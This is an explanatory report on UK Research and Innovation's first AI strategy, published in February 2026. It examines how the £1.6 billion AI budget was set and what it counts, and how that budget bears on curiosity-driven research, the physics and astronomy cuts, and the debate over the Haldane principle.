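# UK Research and Innovation's first AI strategy and its £1.6 billion of funding

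## What UKRI is and how the strategy came about

The UKRI AI Research and Innovation Strategic Framework is the first AI strategy of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the largest public funder of research in the United Kingdom. UKRI published it on 19 February 2026. It covers research on AI itself, the use of AI in other sciences, training, support for companies, the trustworthiness of AI systems, and computing power and data. For each of these six areas, UKRI lists outcomes it wants by 2031. It has set aside about £1.6 billion for AI over the four financial years from April 2026. Ministers and the Treasury made many of the decisions behind the strategy in 2025.

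### The funder and its nine parts

UKRI started work in April 2018 under the Higher Education and Research Act 2017. It brought together seven research councils, each funding one family of disciplines, with Innovate UK, which funds companies, and Research England, which funds universities in England.

| Part of UKRI | What it funds |
|---|---|
| Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC) | arts and humanities |
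| Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC) | biology |
| Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC) | economics, social and behavioural science |
| Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) | engineering, physical sciences, mathematics and computing |
| Medical Research Council (MRC) | medicine and human health |
| Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) | environmental science |
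| Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC) | astronomy, physics and space science, and large research facilities |
| Research England | research and knowledge exchange in English universities |
| Innovate UK | new technology in businesses |

UKRI had a budget of £9.6 billion in 2023-24, according to *UK Research and Innovation* (2025) by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog. It assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants that year; the average grant in 2022-23 was worth £0.5 million. Excluding block grants to universities, 43% of its 2022-23 spending went on basic research, 28% on applied research, and 28% on experimental development, such as a company's trial of a new process. UKRI emphasises this breadth in its AI strategy, where it calls itself the only public body that funds everything from skills and infrastructure to the development of technology.

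UKRI is a non-departmental public body, so it has its own board and chief executive, but a government department sponsors it and a minister answers for it in Parliament. Its sponsor was the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) when the strategy appeared, and has been the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (BIST) since July 2026.

DSIT's *UKRI Framework Document 2025* (2025) sets out the terms between the department and UKRI as they stood at publication. The Secretary of State appoints the board, approves UKRI's strategy and corporate plan, sets its overall budget, decides on major programmes after taking UKRI's advice, and may in serious cases give it directions. Ministers are not supposed to choose between individual research proposals. Under the Haldane principle, which the 2017 Act wrote into law for the research councils, such decisions are best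 taken after each proposal's quality and likely impact have been evaluated, usually by other experts in the field. A minister can therefore decide that AI should have one of UKRI's largest programmes, but should not choose which laboratory wins a grant from it.

The principle does not apply to Innovate UK, so its grants to AI companies lack this protection. The Secretary of State also still takes specific spending decisions that exceed certain limits or have significant policy implications. UKRI's *Our relationship with the government* states more simply that UKRI makes its funding decisions independently of government. That is roughly right for a university chemist's grant application, but it overstates the independence of UKRI as a whole.

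The government also tells UKRI what it wants through more than one channel. The National Audit Office found 105 policy papers from 13 departments, published between 2021 and 2024, in which ministers expected UKRI to play some part. Nobody had merged or ranked them. The auditors also found that UKRI kept no routine central record of which strategic areas its research councils were planning to fund. This was an obvious weakness for a subject like AI, in which almost every council has a stake.

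### Two ways of paying universities

Public money for university research in the UK comes in two streams, an arrangement called dual support. The first is project grants. A researcher or team sends a proposal to a research council, outside experts review it and rank it against others, and the successful applicants receive money for that project.

The second stream consists of block grants. Research England pays each English university a yearly sum set by a formula, and the university decides how to spend it. The main block grant is quality-related research funding, or QR. According to UKRI's *QR funding and the REF*, Research England distributes about £2 billion a year to universities, of which about £1.3 billion depends on the volume and quality of their past research. The Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment held every three to seven years, measures that quality. Universities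 submit examples of their research, evidence of its effects outside academia and a description of their research environment, and 34 subject panels with over 1,000 assessors judge these submissions. The rest depends on other data, such as how much research a university does for charities and businesses and how many postgraduate researchers it supervises. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have their own funding bodies, which use results from the same assessment.

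Project grants can follow a new government priority within months, while block grants change slowly because they rest on an assessment that may be several years old, and universities choose how to spend them. Block grants also subsidise project grants. Research councils pay only 70p to 80p of each pound a project costs, as Times Higher Education explained in *Does the UK really need a dual-support system for research?*, and universities use QR to cover part of the gap. The £1.6 billion for AI is separate from the block grants, but university AI projects may still draw on them. The 2017 Act requires the Secretary of State to consider the balance between the two types of grant when setting budgets.

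### From the AI review to the 2025 budget

Soon after its foundation, UKRI carried out a review of AI in 2019 and 2020, which led to *Transforming our world with AI* (2021). The report looked twenty years ahead, put UKRI's existing AI portfolio at more than £1 billion, and named eleven areas that needed support, including next-generation AI technologies, responsible AI, skills, help for businesses, access to data and computing power, and public engagement. In *UKRI publish new report 'Transforming our world with AI'* (2021), the trade association techUK highlighted the report's diagnosis that the UK ranked third in the world for AI research and innovation but only 11th in its ability to turn them into practical results. Charlotte Deane, the head of EPSRC, made much the same complaint five years later when she introduced the 2026 strategy as a way to unlock "the potential we have long had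 but have not yet fully mobilised".

Within days of the July 2024 election, the new government asked Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired another public research funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, to write a plan for AI. Clifford's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), published on 13 January 2025, made 50 recommendations for expanding the AI sector and spreading the use of AI through the economy and public services. The government replied to each of them the same day, but DSIT's response to the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025) mentions UKRI in only three replies. In those, DSIT undertook to work with UKRI on a prestigious new AI scholarship, an expansion of the Turing AI Fellowships, and the role of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI and data science. The government also accepted a twentyfold expansion of public computing power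 for AI by 2030, part of which UKRI now delivers.

Clifford had recommended using the government's forthcoming Industrial Strategy to speed up the adoption of AI. That strategy, also from 2025, singles out eight sectors for growth:

- advanced manufacturing
- clean energy
- creative industries
- defence
- digital and technologies
- financial services
- life sciences
- professional and business services

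AI has two roles in this scheme. It is one of the technologies in the digital sector, alongside quantum technologies, engineering biology and others, and has its own budget there. Companies in all eight sectors are also supposed to adopt it. UKRI's strategy includes both roles, and the second explains why a research funder writes about productivity in manufacturing and deployment times in the health service.

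The money came through the Spending Review, in which the Treasury settles government departments' budgets for several years at once. UKRI's councils first consult on what they need, and the UKRI board makes a recommendation to its sponsor department. The department submits its own spending plan to the Treasury, the Treasury advises the Cabinet, and the Cabinet decides. The money then passes from the Treasury to the department, then to UKRI and its councils. The review of June 2025 covered the financial years 2026-27 to 2029-30. On 30 October DSIT published its allocation of the research budget, which gave UKRI £38.6 billion, and on 17 December UKRI announced how it would divide that sum.

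It did so in a new way. In earlier settlements UKRI had confirmed a total for each of its nine parts, a practice that it dropped this time, as Times Higher Education reported in *UKRI funding shake-up hands big rise to priority research areas* (2025). UKRI's *Budget allocations for UK Research and Innovation* has four headings instead, for which UKRI uses the word "buckets":

1. Curiosity-driven research, in which researchers choose the questions. Most of the block grants to English universities belong here.
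2. Strategic government and societal priorities, for research with aims that the government has set.
3. Supporting innovative companies, to help firms start, grow and stay in the UK.
4. Enabling and strengthening UK research and development, for the skills, facilities and institutes on which the other three depend.

UKRI set up priority programmes across the second and third buckets, each with one budget and one accountable executive, called the Senior Responsible Owner. In *2026 budget allocations*, UKRI gives AI as its example of a field that matters to several councils and so needs a single programme. Deane was the Senior Responsible Owner for AI when the strategy was published.

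UKRI's chief executive, Ian Chapman, wrote in *Ian Chapman maps the changes to UKRI’s budget between 2026 and 2030* that he wanted to show openly how the organisation gets "from strategy to spending". The AI budget, however, became public two months before the AI strategy, which helps to explain why the strategy contains so little argument about how much AI research the country needs.

### Publication, and the word "first"

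UKRI and the government announced the strategy together on 19 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting of governments and companies. David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, led the British delegation. In the government's press release, *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*, he described turning potential into progress as "the ambition I am bringing to the AI Summit in India". The announcement included little new money. The £1.6 billion had been public since the previous December, and in the notes to its launch statement UKRI marked all three individual investments it had highlighted as previously announced.

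Both bodies called it UKRI's first AI strategy. The claim applies only to UKRI, since the UK government had published its *National AI Strategy* more than four years earlier, in 2021. Even for UKRI it needs some qualification. UKRI's website lists UKRI's own 2021 document under the heading "Strategy", although *How we work in artificial intelligence* calls it a "statement". The 2026 launch material presents the new strategy as building on that document, and the two overlap heavily, with both covering responsible AI, skills, business support, data and computing power.

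The December 2025 allocations gave UKRI a single AI programme with a four-year budget and one executive in charge, which it did not have in 2021. The new strategy also looks five years ahead instead of twenty. *UKRI AI Strategy* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of national AI policies, describes it as UKRI's "first dedicated AI strategy", which is about right. In 2021 UKRI wanted a central organisation, building on the Alan Turing Institute, to bring the research community together, and it treated public engagement as an area of its own. The 2026 framework does not mention the institute and treats public engagement mainly as a skill that some specialists should have.

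### What the document contains

The framework is about a ten-minute read. It opens with a foreword by Deane and a one-sentence vision of a UK that uses AI to drive economic growth, improve lives and tackle major global and societal challenges. UKRI then sets out its role, the conditions it hopes to create and five ways it intends to act: investing for tangible results; supporting work from basic research to commercial use; putting people and skills first; combining long-term funding with the ability to change course; and aligning its own programmes, industry and the public sector.

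The body of the text consists of six priority areas:

- **Technology development and future foundations:** the mathematics, computer science and engineering behind new kinds of AI system.
- **AI transforming research:** the use of AI to make discoveries in other sciences.
- **Developing AI skills and talent:** doctorates, fellowships, training for researchers in other fields, and careers for technical specialists.
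- **Accelerating innovation and adoption for economic growth and societal benefit:** support for AI companies, and for the organisations that might use their products.
- **Championing responsible and trustworthy AI:** research on safety, fairness and accountability, and work with regulators on standards.
- **Building world-class AI-enabling data and infrastructure:** computing power, usable datasets and the staff to run them.

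Each area of the strategy lists outcomes for 2031, followed by actions. Under skills, for example, one outcome is that good career paths for research software engineers, the people who write and maintain scientific code, will be common across the country. The matching action is to encourage employers to adopt recognised career frameworks for these engineers. The strategy has 19 outcomes and 27 actions. Eight of the actions are in the area on innovation and adoption, twice as many as in any other.

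None of the 19 outcomes has a numerical target. UKRI writes of "greater numbers" of leaders and "measurable" economic returns without giving a baseline or a target figure. The National Audit Office had already criticised UKRI for this in May 2025, when it found that none of the organisation's formal objectives was specific, measurable or tied to a date. The AI strategy does set a date for its outcomes, but the Spending Review money runs out before then, in March 2030. UKRI promised that a separate delivery plan with the practical detail would follow "shortly".

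## Where the £1.6 billion comes from and what it counts

The £1.6 billion is the sum of two lines in the budget tables that UKRI published in December 2025. The larger line, £1,133 million over four years, pays for AI research under the heading of government and societal priorities. The smaller, £452 million, comes under support for innovative companies. UKRI gives the total as £1,584 million rather than £1,585 million because it rounded each figure separately.

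| Financial year | Government priorities (£m) | Innovative companies (£m) | Together (£m) | Share of UKRI's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026-27 | 143 | 101 | 244 | 2.6% |
| 2027-28 | 254 | 109 | 363 | 3.8% |
| 2028-29 | 340 | 115 | 455 | 4.6% |
| 2029-30 | 397 | 127 | 524 | 5.2% |
| Four years, as published | 1,133 | 452 | 1,584 | 4.1% |

The percentages are based on the yearly totals for UKRI in the research plans that DSIT (2025) published that October. The funding is "over £1.6 billion" in Deane's foreword to the strategy and "more than £1.6 billion" in Lammy's launch statement, but the amounts in the tables add up to £16 million less than £1.6 billion.

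AI therefore accounts for only about 4% of UKRI's budget, but its yearly funding more than doubles between the first year and the last. That increase of £280 million is more than a third of the growth in UKRI's total annual budget over the same years.

Nearly all of the increase is in the line for government priorities, which almost triples, while the money for companies rises by about a quarter. Companies' share of the AI budget falls from 41% to 24%. Times Higher Education called AI the biggest beneficiary of the rise in spending on government priorities, which if anything understates AI's share. Annual spending under that heading rises by £252 million between 2026-27 and 2029-30, and the AI line within it rises by £254 million, so the other priorities together get no increase.

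The money also comes late, with 15% due in 2026-27 and 62% in the last two years. A third is due in 2029-30 alone, so the research it funds will have only a year or two to contribute to the outcomes UKRI wants by 2031.

### "Record" and "biggest"

In their press releases of 19 February 2026, UKRI and the government both called the £1.6 billion a record and UKRI's biggest single investment area.

It is hard to check whether the £1.6 billion is a record. When UKRI announced its allocations in December, it warned that they could not be directly compared with previous budgets, including past spending on particular sectors. This is because UKRI switched from separate council budgets to the new headings and single programmes. Some of the £1.6 billion will pay for projects that were already running. In its delivery plan for 2026-27, UKRI told the directors of its priority programmes to make the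 best use of existing investments, and said that their plans would depend partly on how much money was already committed.

Earlier figures for UKRI's AI funding are inconsistent. According to The Executive Magazine's *Britain’s £38Bn Investment to Scale UK Talent*, AI funding "will more than double to £1.6 billion", which would put the earlier figure below £800 million. Yet UKRI valued its AI portfolio at more than £1 billion in 2021. The two numbers must count different things, perhaps different periods or kinds of grant. It is quite plausible that UKRI has never before planned to spend this much on AI, given how steeply the budget rises within the four years, but UKRI says there is no proper baseline to check this against.

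"Biggest" is easier to test, since all the lines for 2026 to 2030 are in the same set of tables. These are some of the largest:

| Budget line | Four-year total (£m) |
|---|---|
| Talent, including PhD funding | 3,467 |
| "Wider priorities", including space, climate resilience and food | 2,944 |
| Infrastructure | 2,069 |
| Institutes | 1,630 |
| **AI** | **1,584** |
| Life sciences | 1,508 |
| Advanced manufacturing | 1,336 |

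Curiosity-driven research, at £14 billion, is far larger than any of them. AI comes first only among single sectors and technologies, which is a fair way to read the claim because talent, infrastructure and institutes serve every field and "wider priorities" is a collection of unrelated subjects. The OECD's database entry is worded more carefully, describing AI as the "biggest single targeted investment area".

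Even on that reading, AI is only £76 million, or 5%, ahead of life sciences, and its lead comes from funding in the later years. AI receives £244 million in 2026-27, well below the annual averages of £377 million for life sciences and £334 million for advanced manufacturing.

UKRI wants half of its life sciences investment to be curiosity-driven, and the targeted total of £1,508 million excludes most such research. If UKRI counted everything it spends on each field, AI would probably not receive the most.

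### What is inside the total and what is outside

The £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI carries out for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The UK government disclosed this in its February press release, in a sentence that described the work as "subject to change as delivery plans are finalised". UKRI left that sentence out of its own release, although much of the rest is identical. The budget tables do not separate this work from the programmes UKRI designs itself, so the share of the AI budget that depends on DSIT's plans is unknown.

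In its October plans, DSIT asked readers to treat the figures as a guide. It intended to move money between years when projects ran late, reallocate it when a programme underspent, and withdraw it from investments that were not delivering. The £1.6 billion is therefore a plan that could change, and it is firmer for 2026-27 than for 2029-30.

UKRI's £38.6 billion excludes programmes it administers for other government departments. For example, if the health department paid UKRI to run a competition for AI in hospitals, that money would not appear in the AI lines.

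The £1.6 billion also excludes a good deal of AI research. If a mathematician wins an ordinary EPSRC grant to study why neural networks learn, the money comes from the budget for curiosity-driven research and does not count towards the total. UKRI budgeted £815 million for this kind of applicant-led research across all subjects in 2026-27. In its press release, UKRI mentioned "significant additional AI investment woven through the broader UKRI budget", but gave no figure.

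The strategy covers more than the two AI budget lines fund. Two of its six priority areas are skills, and data and infrastructure, but PhD funding and research infrastructure mostly come under UKRI's fourth heading, which is for strengthening the research system as a whole. UKRI acknowledged in the delivery plan that the six areas cut across all its goals. The £1.6 billion is therefore not strictly the strategy's budget, because it leaves out some of what the strategy covers. UKRI also gave none of the six areas its own budget, so neither the strategy nor the budget tables show how much will go to trustworthy AI or doctoral training.

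The largest single item outside the total is a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh, for which UKRI has a separate budget of £750 million. Leaving it out is defensible, since scientists in many fields will use the machine, but counting it as AI spending would raise the total by almost half, to about £2.35 billion. The government also has about £1 billion for its Compute Roadmap, its plan for public computing power. UKRI says this complements its own investment.

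Other public bodies have their own budgets. DSIT planned £60 million a year, or £240 million over the four years, for the AI Security Institute, the government's centre for testing advanced AI systems. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds high-risk research including some on AI, had £1.22 billion for all its subjects.

### Three sums that UKRI had announced before

The launch publicity also named three specific investments of up to £137 million for AI in scientific discovery, up to £250 million for cloud computing, and £36 million for the DAWN supercomputer in Cambridge. These come to £423 million, and may be part of the £1.6 billion or additional to it. If all three are included, they take up more than a quarter of the money and leave £1,161 million for everything else. The combined total is just over £2 billion if all three are additional.

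Some of the trade press assumed that the £137 million was part of the £1.6 billion. Government Transformation's *UKRI unveils £1.6bn AI strategy to drive research breakthroughs* introduced it with the words "As part of the investment". UKRI wrote only that it would "help to deliver" the three investments under the new strategy, which is true whether or not the £1.6 billion pays for them.

The origins of each sum give some clues:

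- **£137 million for AI in science.** DSIT announced it in November 2025 in its AI for Science Strategy, which UKRI is helping to carry out. Since the £1.6 billion includes work that UKRI does for DSIT, at least part of this sum is probably inside.
- **£250 million for cloud computing.** The government announced it in July 2025 with the Compute Roadmap. UKRI treats the department's money for that roadmap as a complement to its own, so this sum may well be outside. The government's press release omits it from the list of investments and gives no reason.
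- **£36 million for DAWN.** The announcement came in January 2026, a month after UKRI had published its tables and before the new financial year began. It could belong on either side, and some of the money may have gone out before April.

Neither the budget tables nor the two press releases match the three sums to a budget line, so it is unclear how much of the £423 million is included in the £1.6 billion. It is safest not to add the figures together.

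The £1.6 billion has been public since December and is part of several larger totals that ministers had announced earlier. It is included in UKRI's £38.6 billion, which is part of the £58.5 billion that DSIT received for research, which is part of the £86 billion for public research and development across government in the Spending Review of June 2025. Someone who followed the news from that June to the following February would have heard about the same AI money under four different totals. UKRI did attribute the £1.6 billion to "the recent Spending Review settlement", so a careful reader could have worked out that it was not new.

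### Changes since February 2026

UKRI's own figures have hardly changed. In its July 2026 delivery plan, UKRI repeated the December totals for 2026-27 under each of its four headings and took the budgets of the priority programmes from the same tables. It gave no new total for AI and warned that allocations might change during the year. UKRI has edited the web page with the tables at least once since then. The page now attributes the October 2025 plans to BIST, a department established, as UKRI notes elsewhere, on 20 July 2026. The AI figures for government priorities are still those that Times Higher Education reported on the day of publication.

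Treasury cuts to capital budgets are putting pressure on the figures. In June 2026 the government published a Defence Investment Plan, paid for in part by cutting every department's capital budget by 1% over four years. Capital budgets fund long-term investment, which in the UK's public accounts includes research and development. The Budget of 28 October cut them by a further 1% from 2027-28 onwards. In *The Budget*, an article for the news service Research Agenda, Coe (2026) put the combined loss to BIST at around £1 billion, out of a capital allocation of £62 billion.

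UKRI accounts for most of that allocation, but nobody has said how much of the loss it will bear. If every budget line took the same percentage cut, UKRI would lose about £680 million by 2030 and the AI lines about £29 million, leaving an AI total of £1,555 million, which still rounds to £1.6 billion. The AI lines could lose more, because money that UKRI has not yet committed is the easiest to take back, and 85% of the AI budget falls in the three years when the deeper cut applies. They could also be spared, because ministers have treated AI as a priority throughout. Coe does not expect a clear answer before the spending review due in 2027.

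On 9 October Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister since the strategy was published, promised £1 billion through UKRI over four years for innovation clusters, places where universities and companies in one industry are concentrated. *Prime Minister to hand regions innovation funding to build world-leading industries* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) presents this as a new commitment. Twelve days later the science minister, Chris McDonald, told a committee of MPs that it would come from a "reprioritisation of activity within UKRI" (Salmon, 2026, *Where will the £1bn for world-leading clusters come from?*). He ruled out taking it from curiosity-driven research. A senior BIST official, Alexandra Jones, implied that UKRI would look for the money in its spending on government priorities and on companies, the two budget headings that contain the AI funding.

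Those two headings are worth about £15 billion over the four years, so the clusters would take roughly a fifteenth of the money. This need not reduce funding for AI, because Burnham's clusters are to be in the sectors of the Industrial Strategy, and AI belongs to one of them. Coe assumes for now that UKRI will refine existing programmes and rebadge them as "UKRI big bets", the Treasury's new name for them. In that case UKRI could count a grant to an AI cluster in Manchester or Cambridge towards both the £1.6 billion for AI and the £1 billion for clusters. The AI total would stay the same, but location would matter more in deciding who gets the money.

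The Budget did contain new money for AI. *Budget 2026*, an article in the newspaper City AM, puts it at more than £700 million (Koopman, 2026). Most of the large items are for security and direct investment in companies.

The sums in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) include £165 million for defences against biological threats, £120 million more for the AI Security Institute, £70 million for a centre that finds weaknesses in critical computer systems, and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which buys stakes in British AI companies. Coe observed that the Budget's science announcements were mostly outside UKRI's remit. These sums are best read as separate from the £1.6 billion, and they do not replace anything UKRI may lose to the capital cuts.

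## What directed AI funding means for other research

While UKRI's AI funding more than doubles, its budget for curiosity-driven research, in which researchers choose their own questions, barely changes. It falls from £3,653 million in 2026-27 to £3,638 million in 2029-30, according to UKRI's tables.

### A flat budget after inflation

Funding for curiosity-driven research falls by only £15 million, or 0.4%, in cash between 2026-27 and 2029-30, but inflation makes the real cut larger. If prices rise by 2% a year, they will be 6.1% higher after three years (1.02 × 1.02 × 1.02 = 1.061), so £3,638 million in 2029-30 will buy what £3,428 million buys in 2026-27. That is a real-terms cut of £225 million, or 6.2%. At the 1.88% annual inflation the Treasury assumed in the Spending Review, the cut is 5.8%. Curiosity-driven research also falls from about 40% of UKRI's budget to about 36%.

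UKRI says the cash total for curiosity-driven research falls in 2027-28 because it will move some budget lines to other headings that year to make its portfolio more coherent. The Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), which lobbies for research, analysed UKRI's allocations but could not tell how much of the drop was relabelling and how much was a real reduction. The line for block grants also dips in 2027-28 and then only partly recovers, even though UKRI promises that core funding for universities will keep pace with expected inflation.

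UKRI's better answer is its budget for applicant-led grants, which rises from £815 million to £866 million. At 2% inflation the increase is only about £1 million in real terms, but Chapman points out that these grants received £737 million in 2025-26. The budget therefore rises 11% in the first year and then roughly holds its value. Over the four years these grants total £3.3 billion, about half of the at least £6.3 billion that UKRI plans to spend on research grants. The rest goes through programmes for government priorities.

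### AI and the other priorities

The effect of AI's growth is easier to see among the other fields that the government has chosen to favour.

| Budget line under government priorities | 2026-27 (£m) | 2029-30 (£m) | Change (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 143 | 397 | +254 |
| Quantum technologies | 84 | 118 | +34 |
| Life sciences | 286 | 234 | −52 |
| "Wider priorities" | 651 | 510 | −141 |
| Whole heading | 1,924 | 2,176 | +252 |

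Total annual funding for the Industrial Strategy sectors under this heading rises by £323 million, of which £254 million, or 79%, is for AI. Funding for life sciences falls by 18% in cash and about 23% after inflation of 2% a year. This cut affects only one of several funding sources, since biologists and medical researchers can still win applicant-led grants and UKRI has separate money for life sciences companies. CaSE suggested that the fall in "wider priorities" probably reflects the end of existing commitments.

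CaSE also calculated that AI's share rises from 15% to 32% while life sciences' share falls from 31% to 19%. It described these as shares of the whole heading, but they match only the Industrial Strategy part. AI's share of the whole heading rises from 7% to 18%, so it more than doubles on either measure. CaSE could find no explanation of how UKRI had set the amount for each sector.

### The dispute over physics and astronomy

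Physicists and astronomers have protested the loudest. Their main funder is the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), which groups particle physics, astronomy and nuclear physics together as PPAN. In January 2026 its head, Michele Dougherty, warned PPAN researchers that a sustainable budget was likely to be around 70% of its 2024-25 level. In her letter (Dougherty, 2026, *STFC*), she asked how each project would cope with a flat cash budget and with cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%, and at what point it would cease to be viable. STFC had cut new grants by 15% the year before.

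STFC's costs were outgrowing its income. Physics World reported that its core annual budget rises by only £7 million over four years, to £842 million. UKRI expects STFC to pay more for energy, staff and subscriptions to international laboratories such as CERN, the European centre for particle physics. UKRI puts the increase in international costs at 19%, or £55 million a year, although it measures this from 2025-26, when payments were unusually low.

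STFC caused some of the trouble itself. It had expanded its workforce and activities in the previous spending period, and Chapman told MPs that assessments of how many new projects it could fund had been "extremely ambitious". Times Higher Education's *Onwurah* put the savings it needed at £162 million by 2029-30. Heurtier's guest post on a physics blog, *Cuts, Commitments and Contradictions*, quotes evidence in which Patrick Vallance, then science minister, said that other research councils had been covering STFC's overspending.

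In July UKRI decided on much smaller cuts to PPAN research than Dougherty's letter had suggested. Annual spending will fall from £199 million in 2025-26 to £193 million in 2029-30. A cut to 70% of the 2024-25 figure would have left about £144 million. UKRI's *STFC details outcomes for future physics projects* presents the 2.7% reduction as protection for discovery research, but at the Treasury's inflation assumption it is a real-terms cut of about 10%.

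UKRI also made several promises:

- STFC will maintain funding for postdoctoral researchers on PPAN grants at its 2025-26 level, with an increase of 1.88% a year. Research groups had identified more than 200 jobs at risk, according to the Institute of Physics (IOP).
- It will pay all its international subscriptions in full.
- Existing projects will continue to the end of their current grants.
- UKRI will give STFC £135 million of temporary support over three years, using underspends and delays elsewhere in its portfolio.

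STFC will save more on its laboratories and large facilities. The budget falls by 15% for three facilities that serve many sciences, including the Diamond Light Source near Oxford, which produces intense X-rays. STFC's spending on its national laboratories falls by 58%. UKRI will check progress in 2027 and 2028 and may close one of the three facilities if STFC misses its targets.

Nine projects will get no further funding, including an upgrade to LHCb, an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, and British work on the Electron-Ion Collider in the United States. *英国物理学家和天文学家对经费削减感到愤怒* (文, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the journal Nature, values these two at about £49 million and £58.8 million. It also cites a warning from LHCb's leaders that the British withdrawal could end the experiment early, with 80% of its data uncollected. STFC will also stop paying £2.8 million a year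 for e-MERLIN, a network of seven radio telescopes, when the current grant ends in March 2028. The network is the only source of research funding for the Lovell Telescope at Jodrell Bank, near Manchester.

Protests continued through the autumn. The Nobel laureates David Politzer and Giorgio Parisi joined other scientists in condemning the LHCb decision, according to Times Higher Education's *Nobelists urge reversal of UKRI's Cern funding withdrawal* (2026). In late November the trade union Prospect told Chapman it had "lost confidence" in him over the STFC cuts and a voluntary redundancy scheme at UKRI. The science minister, Chris McDonald, and UKRI's chair, Leszek Borysiewicz, backed him, according to Salmon's *Trade union has "lost confidence" in UKRI chief executive* (2026).

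AI spending did not create STFC's deficit. The rising bills have other causes, and PPAN research depends mainly on the curiosity-driven budget, which contains neither of the two AI lines. Vallance and Chapman told the Commons science committee in a letter that certain "vital and significant investments" had not been "tensioned", or weighed, against the PPAN portfolio. Beyond the Vote (2026), a site that summarises parliamentary documents, quotes the letter.

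But UKRI had new money to allocate, and it put much of this into priorities such as AI, on the government's instructions. AI's annual budget grows by £280 million over the period, far more than the £162 million that STFC has to save. The £2.8 million for e-MERLIN is about 0.5% of what AI will receive in 2029-30. Dougherty attributed her review partly to UKRI's move towards more targeted research. UKRI seems to have chosen to fund AI, among other priorities, instead of closing the gap at STFC.

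Physicists may get some of the money back. Dougherty suggested that they could benefit from UKRI's new investment in computing and from its other budget headings. But STFC is cutting its own computing spending by £10 million a year, which will reduce researchers' access to computing.

### The case for doing fewer things, and the case against

Ministers and UKRI defend these choices with the phrase "fewer things, better". They argue that much research needs a minimum level of funding to achieve anything. For example, a team with a tenth of the computing time it needs to train an AI model will not end up with a usable model. Times Higher Education's *More ‘tough decisions’ on science spending to come* quotes Chapman as warning that without hard choices "we won’t be supporting anything at the critical levels needed to truly succeed".

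Liz Kendall, then science secretary, compared research to Olympic sport in a speech on 24 November 2025. Britain won few medals in the 1990s, then concentrated its money on the sports with the best prospects and finished second in the medal table in 2016. She thought British research had similar talent but spread its funding too thinly. When the science committee questioned the cuts, Vallance (2026) reminded it that MPs had also asked for more focus.

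STFC's difficulties are an argument for concentrating funding. The council took on more work than it could afford, other councils paid for the excess, and the eventual correction was more painful than earlier choices would have been. When costs rise faster than the budget, spreading money evenly would make every field lose a little each year without anyone having decided that it should.

A single programme also makes it easier to see what UKRI is doing. Its AI money used to come from around a dozen sources, so even the total was hard to work out. With one programme, UKRI can more easily find duplicated work and gaps.

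Another reason to direct funding to AI is the size of its potential benefits. The UK government's *More targeted R&D investment towards driving UK growth and jobs* cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could be worth up to £47 billion a year to the UK, on average, over a decade. If UKRI's programme produced 1% of that gain, it would return £470 million a year, more than the £396 million it costs in an average year.

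This last argument is weaker than it looks. Most of the gain would come from using AI, and British companies can use systems developed abroad. The government also cites a return of £8 for every £1 of public research spending, but this figure, repeated in CaSE's *Analysis of DSIT R&D budget allocations* (2025), is an average for all civil research. It supports funding research in general, but not favouring AI over other fields such as astronomy.

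The Olympic comparison is also limited because sports officials know years in advance which events will take place and what counts as winning, whereas nobody knows which field will produce the next important discovery. CaSE warned that Britain's strengths will change and that UKRI must remain able to support new fields. Paul Howarth, then president-elect of the Institute of Physics, similarly cautioned in December 2025 against hasty cuts to early-stage research that pays off only in the long run. Tara Shears, a physicist at the University of Liverpool, argues that cuts to fundamental physics also put industry at risk by reducing the supply of skilled people and new technology that companies depend on.

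Cuts to other research are also harder to reverse than increases in AI funding. UKRI can slow the growth of AI funding in any year, but it cannot quickly reassemble a team of telescope engineers. Prospect fears a permanent loss of expertise at STFC's facilities. On balance, the case for a single, well-funded AI programme is convincing. The case for nearly tripling one of its budget lines in three years is much less convincing, because UKRI has not explained why AI needs that amount or what the same money would have achieved elsewhere.

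### Who should choose

Some critics accuse the government of breaching the Haldane principle, under which ministers may set broad priorities but researchers choose the projects. They object more to ministers choosing AI than to the choice itself. Times Higher Education's *Kendall* (2025) reports the accusation and Kendall's reply but does not name the critics.

Kendall traced the principle to the Haldane Report of 1918, which favoured using independent bodies rather than busy officials to carry out public research. She argued that people had misread it in the 1960s and again in the 1980s as a demand to separate public research completely from public policy. She saw a "clear middle ground" between political control and letting all researchers direct themselves.

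She is right about the law, because a minister who gives AI a large budget has not chosen individual projects. The critics have a stronger argument if they say that directed funding narrows researchers' freedom. An astronomer whose project doesn't involve AI cannot compete for money that UKRI has reserved for AI, however highly reviewers rate the project.

In the physics dispute, the protesters wanted ministers to step in. Before the October 2026 Budget, the physicist Brian Cox and Steve Rotheram, the mayor of the Liverpool City Region, signed a letter urging the chancellor to reverse the cuts (*Burnham ally urges chancellor to reverse physics cuts*, Times Higher Education, 2026). The chancellor did not reverse them. Coe expected this to disappoint campaigners for Jodrell Bank, but took it as a sign that the division between the government's decisions and UKRI's was holding, since that principle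 is meant to prevent ministers from rescuing a single telescope.

### The Conservative plan for defence

The Conservatives, the main opposition party, would take a much larger sum out of UKRI's existing programmes. In a speech on 11 April 2026, their leader, Kemi Badenoch, repeated that she wanted to move £2 billion a year from UKRI to defence for three years. The party said it would find the money by cutting "wasteful" or "nonsense" research grants. CaSE (2026) calculated that the annual cut was more than 20% of UKRI's budget for 2026-27 and asked the party how it would limit the damage.

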